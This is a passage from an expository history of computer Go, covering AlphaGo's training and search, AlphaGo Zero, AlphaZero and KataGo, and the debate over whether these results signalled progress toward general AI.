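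Progress on the full board was probably slowing. On KGS, programs gained ten ranks between the arrival of tree search in 2006 and January 2012, or nearly two a year, but Crazy Stone gained only one rank in the following 26 months. Part of the slowdown comes from the scale, since a rank is worth more Elo points among strong players. Progress still slows when ranks are converted to Elo with the European formula, from about 300 points a year up to 2012 to about 100 a year afterwards. However, whole ranks are a coarse measure over 26 months, and Crazy Stone's true gain could have been anything from almost nothing to nearly two ranks. Handicap games also showed no clear improvement between 2013 and 2014, when Crazy Stone beat two 9 dan professionals, each time with a four-stone handicap.

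At the 2012–2014 pace of about half a rank a year, programs would have needed about eight more years to match a 9 dan professional, so Coulom's guess in May 2014 that it might take ten was sensible given that trend. Faster computers could run more playouts, but the playouts would still give wrong results for the same fights. Late in 2014, Go programmers began trying deep neural networks, which can learn from examples to recognise good moves.

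## AlphaGo and its successors pass the professionals, 2015 to 2017

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, which no program had done before, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked player in the world. DeepMind, the London company that built it, kept Monte Carlo tree search but guided it with neural networks that had learned to suggest moves and judge positions. Several members of the team had worked on Go for years, including David Silver, who had helped develop RAVE, and Aja Huang, who had studied the weaknesses of Monte Carlo programs with Müller.

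### Three stages of training

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training compares its output with the right answer for many examples and shifts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. AlphaGo's networks processed the board in a series of layers. Each layer applied one set of small filters at every point, so a network that learned a shape in one corner could recognise it in another.

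*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages of training. The first produced a policy network, which takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from the games of KGS players ranked 6 to 9 dan, each time raising the probability of the move the human had chosen. Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). On new positions, the network's first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. Its inputs included some hand-written features, such as the result of a ladder search at each point.

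In the second stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself in one day. Training made its moves slightly more probable after a win and slightly less probable after a loss. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2 dan program that ran 100,000 playouts per move.

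The third stage produced a value network, which takes a position and estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). The first attempt used positions from human games and failed. Successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised whole games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained the network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. That training took another week on 50 GPUs.

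The value network most directly supplied what earlier programs had lacked, a way to estimate who is ahead in an unfinished position. One evaluation was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the strong self-play network, and needed 15,000 times less computation. One contributor to a mailing-list thread that shares the AlphaGo paper's title, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Huang, 2016), wrote that the value network did what computer Go had failed to do for over 20 years.

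### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo used the policy network to decide where to search and the value network to help score the positions it reached. At each position in the tree, it selected the move with the highest

score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 to +1 for the player whose turn it is. P is the policy network's probability for the move. As in UCT, N counts the simulations for the move and T counts those for the whole position. DeepMind set the constant c to 5. The second term is again an exploration bonus, but it is now proportional to P, so the search starts with the moves a strong human would be likely to play.

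Suppose Black has three candidate moves after 100 simulations, so that the bonus is 50 × P / (1 + N).

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.30 | 24 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.10 | 6 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

AlphaGo selects B and continues down the tree by the same rule until it reaches the end of the stored moves. It scores the position there in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and a fast playout gives a result z of +1 or −1. The final score is their average:

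V = 0.5 × v + 0.5 × z

If v is −0.2 (a 40% chance of winning) and Black loses the playout, V is −0.6. B's average falls from −0.05 to −0.07, and its bonus shrinks because N is now 25. Its score drops to 0.51, so AlphaGo selects A for the next simulation. If Black had won the playout, V would have been 0.4, B's score would have stayed at 0.55, and AlphaGo would have selected B again. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations.

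The playouts used a much simpler move predictor. It matched the human move only 24% of the time, but took 2 microseconds per move instead of the policy network's 3 milliseconds. The policy network trained only on human games worked better in the search than its stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues think this was because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on a single best one.

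### What happened when DeepMind removed parts

DeepMind played versions of AlphaGo with parts removed against one another and against other programs, with five seconds per move. All the AlphaGo versions ran on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. A simpler pattern-based predictor suggested moves for the search in versions that lacked the policy network.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2890 |
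| Policy network and playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2177 |
| Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Crazy Stone, for comparison | 1929 |
| Value network only | 1655 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |
| Playouts only | 1457 |

AlphaGo's rating fell by 813 points without the policy network, 713 without the playouts, and 474 without the value network. The program therefore depended least on the value network, which looks like the answer to the old problem of judging positions. The policy network's good suggestions about where to play had made the playouts much more useful, since the search no longer wasted most of its simulations on poor moves.

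The value network was still important. With the policy network and no playouts, it beat every earlier program. It also added 620 points to the version with only playouts. The value network and the playouts probably made different mistakes. The value network had learned from games between strong players but could miss a tactical detail, while a playout followed one line to the end but played it badly. AlphaGo's judgement came from both networks, but more from the policy network's choice of candidate moves than from the value network's estimate of who was ahead.

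### From other programs to Fan Hui

The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen. The announcement, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), rounds this to all but one of 500. It also gave opponents a four-stone handicap and won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. AlphaGo, as White, kept komi of 7½ points, so the handicap offset three ranks instead of the usual three and a half. By the European formula, AlphaGo was about four stones stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. A version running on many machines, with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs, beat the single-machine version in 77% of games, which adds nearly another stone.

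From 5 to 9 October 2015, this larger version played Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional and three-time European champion. They played five formal games with an hour per player, followed by three periods of 30 seconds, and five informal games with only the 30-second periods. Fan had chosen these conditions, and both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal games 3–2, though reports of the match often leave out Fan's two wins.

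These results give two estimates of the remaining gap. The games against other programs suggest that AlphaGo was already level with an average 9 dan professional or slightly stronger. Its eight wins in ten games against Fan, a 2 dan professional, put it about one stone above him and still about a stone below a 9 dan. Games between programs can exaggerate differences in strength, because the stronger program may exploit the same weakness repeatedly. The estimate based on Fan's games is therefore safer, although ten games leave room for error.

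### Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

Many Go programmers expected Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, to beat AlphaGo in March 2016. In the mailing-list thread, Petr Baudis, an author of Pachi, wrote that AlphaGo had not solved the reading problems of tree search and had only compensated for them with great intuition. He expected it to collapse if Lee could steer a game into a confusing fight. According to a comment quoted in Huang's thread, Ke Jie, another world champion, gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance.

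They were judging the October version, and DeepMind had improved it since. The new networks were larger, and the value network had learned from games played by the whole program instead of by the policy network alone. The new version ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. In later tests, DeepMind rated it nearly 600 Elo points above the version that had played Fan. It beat Lee four games to one in Seoul, where each player had two hours per game.

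In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised the professional commentators. It placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above a white stone, where players would normally have stayed lower. DeepMind said the policy network had given the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could still find it because the selection rule gives an untried move a bonus that grows as the search continues. With the settings published in 2016, the bonus for a move with that probability is 0.05 after 10,000 simulations and 0.5 after a million, so a low probability delays a move but doesn't exclude it. Once the search tries the move, good results can raise Q enough for the search to keep considering it.

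Lee won the fourth game in roughly the way Baudis had predicted. With move 78 he wedged a white stone between black ones in the centre during a complicated fight, and AlphaGo answered badly. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances was still about 70% at move 79 and dropped only around move 87. AlphaGo resigned after move 180. The networks had made such failures much rarer, but the search could still miss a surprising tactical sequence.

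Winning four of five games corresponds to an advantage in strength of about one stone at this level. But an equally strong player would win at least four of five about 19% of the time, so the match alone left some doubt about who was stronger.

A later version, AlphaGo Master, removed most of that doubt by winning all 60 of its online games against top professionals by January 2017. A program with a 95% chance of winning each game would win all 60 less than 5% of the time. The games were fast, which favours a machine. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in a slower match in Wuzhen, China. It won the first game by only half a point, which is typical of a program that maximises its chance of winning instead of its score. Okun reported from Wuzhen that DeepMind had trained this version entirely on games that earlier versions had played against themselves.

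Grace considers 2017 a reasonable date for when programs passed the best human player, but cautions that beating Ke in one three-game match does not prove that AlphaGo was better overall. An equal player would win all three games one time in eight, so the 60 online wins are stronger evidence.

### AlphaGo Zero learns without human games

DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It learned without human games, hand-written features such as ladder results, or playouts. One network replaced the previous two and gave both the move probabilities and the value. DeepMind still built in the exact rules of Go, a network structure suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position.

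AlphaGo Zero's weights were random at first, so its first games were almost random too. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulations guided by its current network. This search usually chose better moves than the network would have chosen alone, so the network trained on those moves. It also learned to predict each game's winner, which was determined by the rules. As the network improved, so did the search, which then produced better moves for further training.

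The training minimised

(z − v)² − Σ π × log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the game's actual result and v the network's prediction. For each move, π is the share that the search gave it, p is the network's probability, and the sum runs over all moves. If Black won (z = 1) and the network had predicted 0.2, the first term is 0.64, and moving the prediction closer to 1 reduces it. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search.

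Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat that version 100–0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, using 4 TPUs to the older version's 48. A second training run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

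| Version | Hardware in DeepMind's tests | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Played Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| Played Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

These ratings come from games between programs and can't be converted directly into handicap stones against people. The network from the 40-day run, playing without search, was rated 3055, close to the rating of the full program that had beaten Fan.

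To find out whether human games would have helped, the team trained a network of the same design to imitate strong players. This network was better at predicting human moves and started out stronger, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero found many standard corner sequences on its own and later came to prefer some new ones. It was slow to understand ladders, long forced sequences across the board that beginners learn early.

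### AlphaZero plays chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) described AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero no longer relied on rotations and reflections, because chess and shogi lack those symmetries. It also allowed for draws. Its settings were almost identical in all three games.

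Training used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to adjust the network. The opponents in the table were the chess program Stockfish, the shogi program Elmo and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Each match had 100 games, with one minute per move.

| Game | Training time to pass a strong program | Match opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
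| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 8 hours (the version that beat Lee) | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

The short training times depended on thousands of chips. At chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing which positions to examine and judging them well. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), DeepMind's announcement of a fuller evaluation, reports that the evaluation confirmed and updated these results.

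Chess was a good test of whether the method depended on Go, because Go suits this kind of network unusually well. The rules of Go are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points, whereas chess has special rules for particular squares, and a queen can affect a square on the far side of the board. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

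The same learning method worked for all three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, so the one that had learned Go could not play chess. The games also all have exact rules and end with a clear result, and a computer can simulate millions of them.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

In early 2015, the best Go programs were about four stones weaker than a 9 dan professional. By March 2016, AlphaGo was probably about one stone stronger than one of the strongest 9 dan professionals, a gain of about five stones in little more than a year.

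The rate at which Go programs improved before AlphaGo is uncertain. Grace's 2013 survey of progress in algorithms found that they had gained about one stone a year over three decades, with roughly half the gain due to faster hardware. Some of her early figures were informed guesses by Fotland and a Go wiki. KGS ranks suggest a gain of nearly two stones a year from 2006 to early 2012 and about half a stone a year afterwards. AlphaGo's gain therefore equals between two and a half and ten years of earlier progress.

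The advance looks more gradual over a longer period. Grace estimates that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level to surpassing the best player. They had covered most of that range before AlphaGo appeared, and only the last few handicap stones, which had looked the hardest, were gained suddenly.

More hardware during play explains only about a third of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. The version that played Fan was rated 3140, which was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone. With just two GPUs, AlphaGo was still rated 2738, some 800 points above Crazy Stone, so the additional GPUs and machines account for about 400 points. Going from 8 GPUs to 176, along with far more CPUs, raised AlphaGo's rating from 2890 to 3140, or about 56 points for each doubling of GPUs. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) concludes from DeepMind's data that exponential growth in hardware brought only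 roughly linear growth in Elo.

The other two thirds came from the networks, but that gain reflects computing power as well as better ideas. Training the networks took about 1,450 GPU-days over three stages, not counting the generation of 30 million games for the value network. Baudis thought huge computing resources were a large part of AlphaGo's success, and that even a tenth of the value network's training would be difficult for an individual programmer. He added that making so much hardware useful was also hard, as anyone who had tried to run tree search on a cluster knew.

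DeepMind also spent far more on people. The 2016 paper has 20 authors, whereas many earlier programs had only one or two. Google had bought the company in 2014, for over $500 million according to course notes from the University of Alberta, but that price covered much more than a Go project.

*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage just before the Lee match, quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the win over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength". Brundage argued that the jump looks somewhat less sudden after accounting for the extra effort, data and hardware behind AlphaGo, since small teams had produced the earlier trend. Other groups were already making progress with neural networks. A Facebook program had reached 5 dan on KGS, two or three ranks higher than a few months before. Fotland expected several strong programs using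 techniques like AlphaGo's within a year.

DeepMind's spending probably brought the win forward by a few years, but it would have been hard to get the same result by spending money on the old method. If Crazy Stone had gained 56 points from each doubling of its hardware, it would have needed about three million times as much hardware to match the version of AlphaGo that played Fan. Even at 129 points per doubling, the average gain when DeepMind increased the number of parallel searches on one machine from 1 to 40, it would have needed nearly 700 times as much.

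Silver and colleagues ran a more controlled test of the method with later versions of AlphaGo. They trained several network designs on the same self-play games and gave each the same search and thinking time. Switching to a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about another 600.

Generating those games took a lot of computation, however. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run would have required some 1,500 copies of AlphaGo Zero running continuously. The method replaced human games with millions of its own, so only an organisation with a great deal of computing power could have used it at that speed in 2017.

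## How AlphaGo's win was read as evidence about general intelligence, 2016 and 2017

When DeepMind announced in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, several leading AI researchers were at least as interested in the method as in the result. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected their reactions for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Francesca Rossi of IBM had not expected the result so soon, and thought the techniques seemed general enough to work outside games. Bart Selman ranked AlphaGo above Deep Blue as research, because it combined deep learning with search, but below it as a performance, because Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, the best chess player in the world. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, called AlphaGo "a very powerful system for Go" and could not yet say whether the event was as big as Kasparov's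 defeat. None of the three told Conn that general AI was near.

Demis Hassabis described AlphaGo's result as a major advance in game research but made only modest claims for it beyond games. He told Dunham, in *Man vs machine*, that Go had been the "holy grail" of AI since Deep Blue, but added, "We're still talking about a game here." He also volunteered that AlphaGo needed millions of practice games, while a human expert needs thousands. His team hoped the work would lead to better phone assistants, then medical diagnosis, and eventually programs that would work with scientists. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalled knowing at the moment of victory in Seoul that the technology was ready for science, a more confident view than any he gave Dunham before the match.

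### Yudkowsky's warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, had long warned about superhuman AI. In a Facebook post that January, he wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that little time was left, though Deep Blue's win and robotic cars had not been.

Yudkowsky started from the failure of chess methods at Go. He argued that people learn the game intuitively because the human cortex learns in a way that works on many kinds of problem. Now a neural network had learned it too, and a single network design had already learned to play many old computer games, so artificial networks might be starting to generalise as the cortex does. He thought the result suggested that human intelligence is not very complicated and that existing algorithms had begun to capture some of its basic principles. He did not claim that deep learning would be enough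 without further methods.

He also put AlphaGo at least a decade ahead of the trend, which he took as evidence against the view that AI always improves smoothly. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in AI's programming ability, still below human level but enough to do things that people had considered impossibly difficult for AI.

The decade is the weakest part of this argument because it matches only the highest of the earlier estimates, which started at two and a half years. Some people had also expected a win fairly soon. Brundage reports that Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. (The slowdown after 2012 would probably have made him push the date back.) In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, predicted that it would take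 five years at most. On the eve of the Lee match, forecasts on the public sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus both put AlphaGo's chance of winning at roughly 65%. The surprise came mainly in January, and not all well-informed people shared it.

One commenter objected more sharply to his inference from Go to general ability, writing in an online discussion of Silver and Hassabis's announcement that the argument "proves too much". When programs mastered checkers and chess, people could have said that search was the foundation of intelligence and that only better rules of thumb were missing. They could have said the same when Monte Carlo programs reached amateur dan level, since professionals don't have a different kind of cortex from strong amateurs.

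Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that the brain uses similar circuitry for vision and most other thinking, so networks that had become very good at both images and Go might soon become good at everything. The first commenter replied that a laptop uses the same circuitry for a spreadsheet and a video game, which doesn't make the two programs alike.

The objection is right that matching a human skill doesn't show that a machine uses the human method, but it is less fair to the rest of Yudkowsky's case. AlphaGo's networks belonged to a family that was already learning to recognise photographs, which chess search had never done, and that breadth is better evidence of generality than the Go result alone. But these tasks all suited the technique. Go in particular gives a learning program complete information, fixed rules and a clear result at the end of each game. Commenters contrasted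 this with modelling the American economy, where data from the 1950s may no longer apply, and with everyday situations where nobody can tell which of many earlier actions caused a success.

### Hanson's many modules

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about these questions for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their exchanges as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for a single AI system improving so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky considered this a serious danger, and Hanson thought it very unlikely.

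Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016) records his reasons a month after the Lee match. Hanson thinks the brain consists of many different modules, and that even a single mental task may use several of them. The more modules there are, the less an improvement to one helps the whole. If there were 50 equally important modules, for example, perfecting one would remove only 2% of the distance to human level. Hanson compares this with business, where a better search algorithm gave Google a large advantage in its own industry, but not over every other firm in the world economy.

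The Open Philanthropy staff who interviewed Hanson suggested that a few insights might produce a program that quickly learns how to do many things. The finished system could be as complicated as Hanson expected without people having to design each part. The dispute depends far more on whether general AI needs many separate inventions or only a few good learning methods than on how well AlphaGo played.

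### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero brought the question back in October 2017, because it played better than its predecessors with fewer parts and no human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this in his favour on three points:

- **Knowledge.** As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge of each field was supposed to limit how fast AI could advance. AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved.
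- **One laboratory.** Hanson expected AI to depend on components from many specialised companies, so that no single developer could get far ahead. DeepMind had got far ahead with a fairly simple program.
- **Speed.** In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far beyond them, even though no program had redesigned itself.

He admitted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

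Hanson replied that they had never disagreed about single tasks. He had asked whether one system could outgrow the whole world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Programmers still solved most problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, and he saw no sign that this would stop. He thought progress, averaged over all fields, had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

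The result can still count as evidence for Yudkowsky's view even though he failed to predict it. Suppose such a program had a 5% chance of appearing by 2017 on his view and a 2% chance on Hanson's. The result would then favour Yudkowsky by 2.5 to 1, though it surprised them both. Hanson in effect put the ratio close to 1, because his view also allows for a powerful new tool now and then. That seems too low, because AlphaGo Zero had improved by losing parts, which is less expected on Hanson's view. One reader who leaned towards Hanson said that a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would be a strong reason to switch sides. By 2017 Go was one good example of this, and image recognition was arguably another.

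Yudkowsky's point about knowledge is the weakest of his three as evidence about anything outside Go. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules, and in principle everything about good play follows from them, so the program could rediscover in days what people had taken centuries to find. Another reader pointed out that nobody can work out facts about China from rules alone. Yudkowsky expected this kind of answer. He wanted its supporters to state their assumption that the world contains facts even a very fast learner can't pick up quickly, so that later evidence could refute it.

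The evidence that one laboratory could advance largely on its own is mixed. Few others could have matched DeepMind's computing power, as Yudkowsky noted. But AlphaGo Zero's newer network design came from Microsoft's published work on image recognition, which broadly fits Hanson's expectation that laboratories would use components made elsewhere and freely shared.

Yudkowsky was also summarising Hanson from memory. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score both men's predictions against the original text, warns that people's memories of the debate differ somewhat from what the two said. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a later discussion with the research group AI Impacts, Hanson listed some things that could change his mind. He named single large innovations that make a big difference to a system's performance, particularly evidence that human brains differ from those of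 other primates in some important design feature. He also suggested watching how fast machines take over American jobs. AlphaGo Zero could count as a large innovation, but only in the game of Go.

### What AlphaGo still lacked

Researchers who played down the win mostly pointed to two abilities that AlphaGo lacked. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, told the reporter George Johnson that the program recognised only patterns on Go boards and could not generalise even to similar games with different rules. She added that it needed millions of examples, while people seem to need only a few. Johnson's article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted from The New York Times, appeared a month after the Lee match.

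AlphaZero's success at chess and shogi only partly answered the complaint about generalising, since each game needed its own network. Brundage had made a similar point before the Lee match. He wrote that progress so far was towards "general approaches for building narrow systems", which would not necessarily bring anyone much closer to a general system. He thought a general system would have to apply what it learned in one task to others.

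Le Roux and Mollard (2016) interviewed three researchers for *Game over?* on the eve of the Lee match. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, said that a win would be an important symbolic moment, but that machines might never reproduce common sense or humour. Nick Bostrom of Oxford University found AlphaGo more interesting than Deep Blue because its algorithms were potentially more general-purpose. His colleague Anders Sandberg said a machine would have "true" intelligence if it could do new things when needed. AlphaGo did not meet that standard because it could only play Go.

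The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a talk in November 2017 on why general AI had not arrived. MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017) reports that he thought automated diagnosis and household robots, among other things, still had a long way to go. AlphaGo could play millions of practice games in which its mistakes did no harm, but a program cannot practise diagnosis or housework that way.

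### The Go question in the 2016 survey

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They invited 1,634 people, and 352 replied in May and June 2016, soon after the Lee match. A program had already beaten a top professional, so the researchers asked when one would do so after playing only as many practice games as the best human players. They told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself and Lee about 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to 1.

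The 42 people asked this question gave a median estimate of 17.6 years, or about 2034. Respondents to other questions expected several quite different abilities to arrive sooner.

| Task | Median wait from 2016, in years |
|---|---|
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players in half of games | 6.0 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 8.2 |
| Recognise a new kind of object after seeing one labelled picture | 9.4 |
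| Play an unfamiliar computer game like a human novice within ten minutes | 12.4 |
| Beat the best Go players after a human number of games | 17.6 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 33.8 |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 43.4 |

Researchers thus still considered Go hard if the program had to learn it with as little practice as a person. They gave a 50% chance that general AI, which they defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, would arrive within 45 years. Their estimate for mathematical research was similar, so by their estimates success there would have been a much stronger sign of approaching general AI than any win at Go. They expected AI to manage simple programming fairly soon, with an estimate of 8.2 years, so progress in programming would have to go well beyond simple tasks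 to count as the sign that Yudkowsky had described.

At first, DeepMind quickly reduced the number of training games. The figure of 100 million was a guess. DeepMind's published training for the version that beat Fan used about 31 million self-play games, some 600 times Lee's total. AlphaGo Zero had played only about 2.5 million, or 50 times Lee's total, when it overtook the version that had beaten him. Yet *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found that only two of the 2016 milestones, those for Atari games and poker, had been reached by January 2022, while respondents' forecasts had implied about four. The Go milestone may have remained open partly because few laboratories had a reason to pursue it once they could generate as many games as they liked.

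Professionals also learn by studying other people's games, which a count of the games they have played leaves out. In the discussion of the January announcement, one commenter estimated that a professional might know up to 100,000 such games, while others thought tens of thousands more likely. By either estimate, AlphaGo's 160,000 human games were not vastly more than a professional sees. Nearly all of its additional games came from self-play.

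The survey cannot show how much the Lee match changed researchers' expectations of general AI, because nobody had asked them the same question before the match. Later rounds do show how expectations changed after AlphaGo Zero. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2016 respondents gave general AI an even chance of arriving by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents in 2023 also expected the Go milestone to be reached within ten years.

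So if AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero brought researchers' forecasts forward at all, the effect was small or something else cancelled it. However, these forecasts are an imprecise measure because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2016 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast rose from 45 years to 122.

### Did the sceptics move the goalposts?

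People often stop calling a skill intelligent once a machine has it, a habit known as the AI effect. Hofstadter's remark in 1996 that chess had turned out not to require thought is a clear example. If sceptics respond this way to every success, their response is not evidence about AI, because they would have responded the same way whatever the success was. But dropping a test can be reasonable when someone discovers that a machine can pass it with less than they had assumed. What people said before the result helps to distinguish these cases.

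Johnson changed his test in 2016. He quoted his own 1997 claim about what a win would show and commented, "That doesn't seem so true anymore." He didn't deny that AlphaGo had the skill he had asked for, and even mentioned the phrase "bottled intuition", but he gave up the assumption that a machine with this skill would be close to human intelligence in other ways. Piet Hut had already made a point similar to Johnson's new reason, about human learning, in the 1997 article. Hut told Johnson in 2016 that his own forecast, that a win would take a hundred years or more, had been "way off, clearly". He was correcting only the date, since he had not said that a win would show general intelligence.

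Most of the other sceptics had stated their criteria in advance. McCarthy named common sense and the ability to learn by reading years before AlphaGo existed. Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) suggested that the technique might be nearing its limits, but he had already published doubts in 2012. Hanson's modules came from his earlier debate with Yudkowsky. They may have been wrong about what general AI requires, but they didn't invent their objections to explain away a defeat. Ganascia also spoke before the Lee match, though "common sense" and "humour" are vague enough that he could always say a machine's version wasn't the real thing.

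Brundage proposed the best test the day before the match began. He wrote that people should consider AlphaGo's methods more general if self-play alone was enough, or if similar networks became superhuman at other games. Both happened within two years.

Yudkowsky's own marker does less well by this standard. He wrote that he had earlier named faster-than-trend progress at Go by a neural network as a warning sign, but only in private conversations, which outsiders can't check. He announced his next warning sign, a jump in programming, in public.

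### Which steps of the marker argument held

Johnson had originally argued from judgement at Go to judgement in general, and from there to general AI. AlphaGo's win supported the first step, that playing Go well requires judgement. Programs had failed to beat top professionals by search alone, and succeeded once neural networks had learned which moves were worth considering and who was ahead. AlphaGo may not have judged positions as people do, but it needed something that served the same purpose.

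AlphaGo was better at Go than any human, but it couldn't play noughts and crosses. In people, the judgement needed to play Go well goes with broad ability. AlphaGo showed that a program can have that judgement without being able to use it elsewhere.

The narrower argument, that a win would probably come from progress in machine learning that others could reuse, held up well. Success at chess and shogi confirmed it by the end of 2017, though both games resemble Go in the ways that matter to a learning program. In the earlier illustration, a win by a method that works well outside Go raised confidence in near-term general AI from 10% to 61%. Success at two more board games doesn't justify a rise that large. If such limited success were only twice as likely if general AI was near as if it wasn't, confidence would rise from 10% to 18%.

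## Machine strength against professionals, 2018 to 2026

By 2026 Go programs, once weaker than professionals, were stronger. In July of that year Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world, took a two-stone handicap against the program KataGo and won two games out of three. KataGo is free and was running on four gaming graphics cards. Yet a person who knows KataGo's worst weakness can beat it while giving it nine stones, so the gap depends heavily on what the opponent knows.

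### How KataGo made self-play cheaper

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, published KataGo in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it starts from random play and learns from its own games. AlphaZero's main training run for Go took about 41 TPU-years, and ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of the method, took about 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo overtook ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, which is 1.4 GPU-years, or about a fiftieth of ELF's computation.

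KataGo still played 4.2 million games, not far short of the 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, but each game took much less computation, partly because Wu varied how long the program searched. A network needs many games to learn to predict winners, because each game has only one result, but those games can be played with quick searches. It needs thorough searches to learn to suggest moves, because a quick search rarely finds anything better than the network's own first choice. KataGo therefore searched thoroughly on a random quarter of its turns, searched quickly on the others, and trained only on the thorough ones. It averaged 225 simulations a move at first and 400 later, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600.

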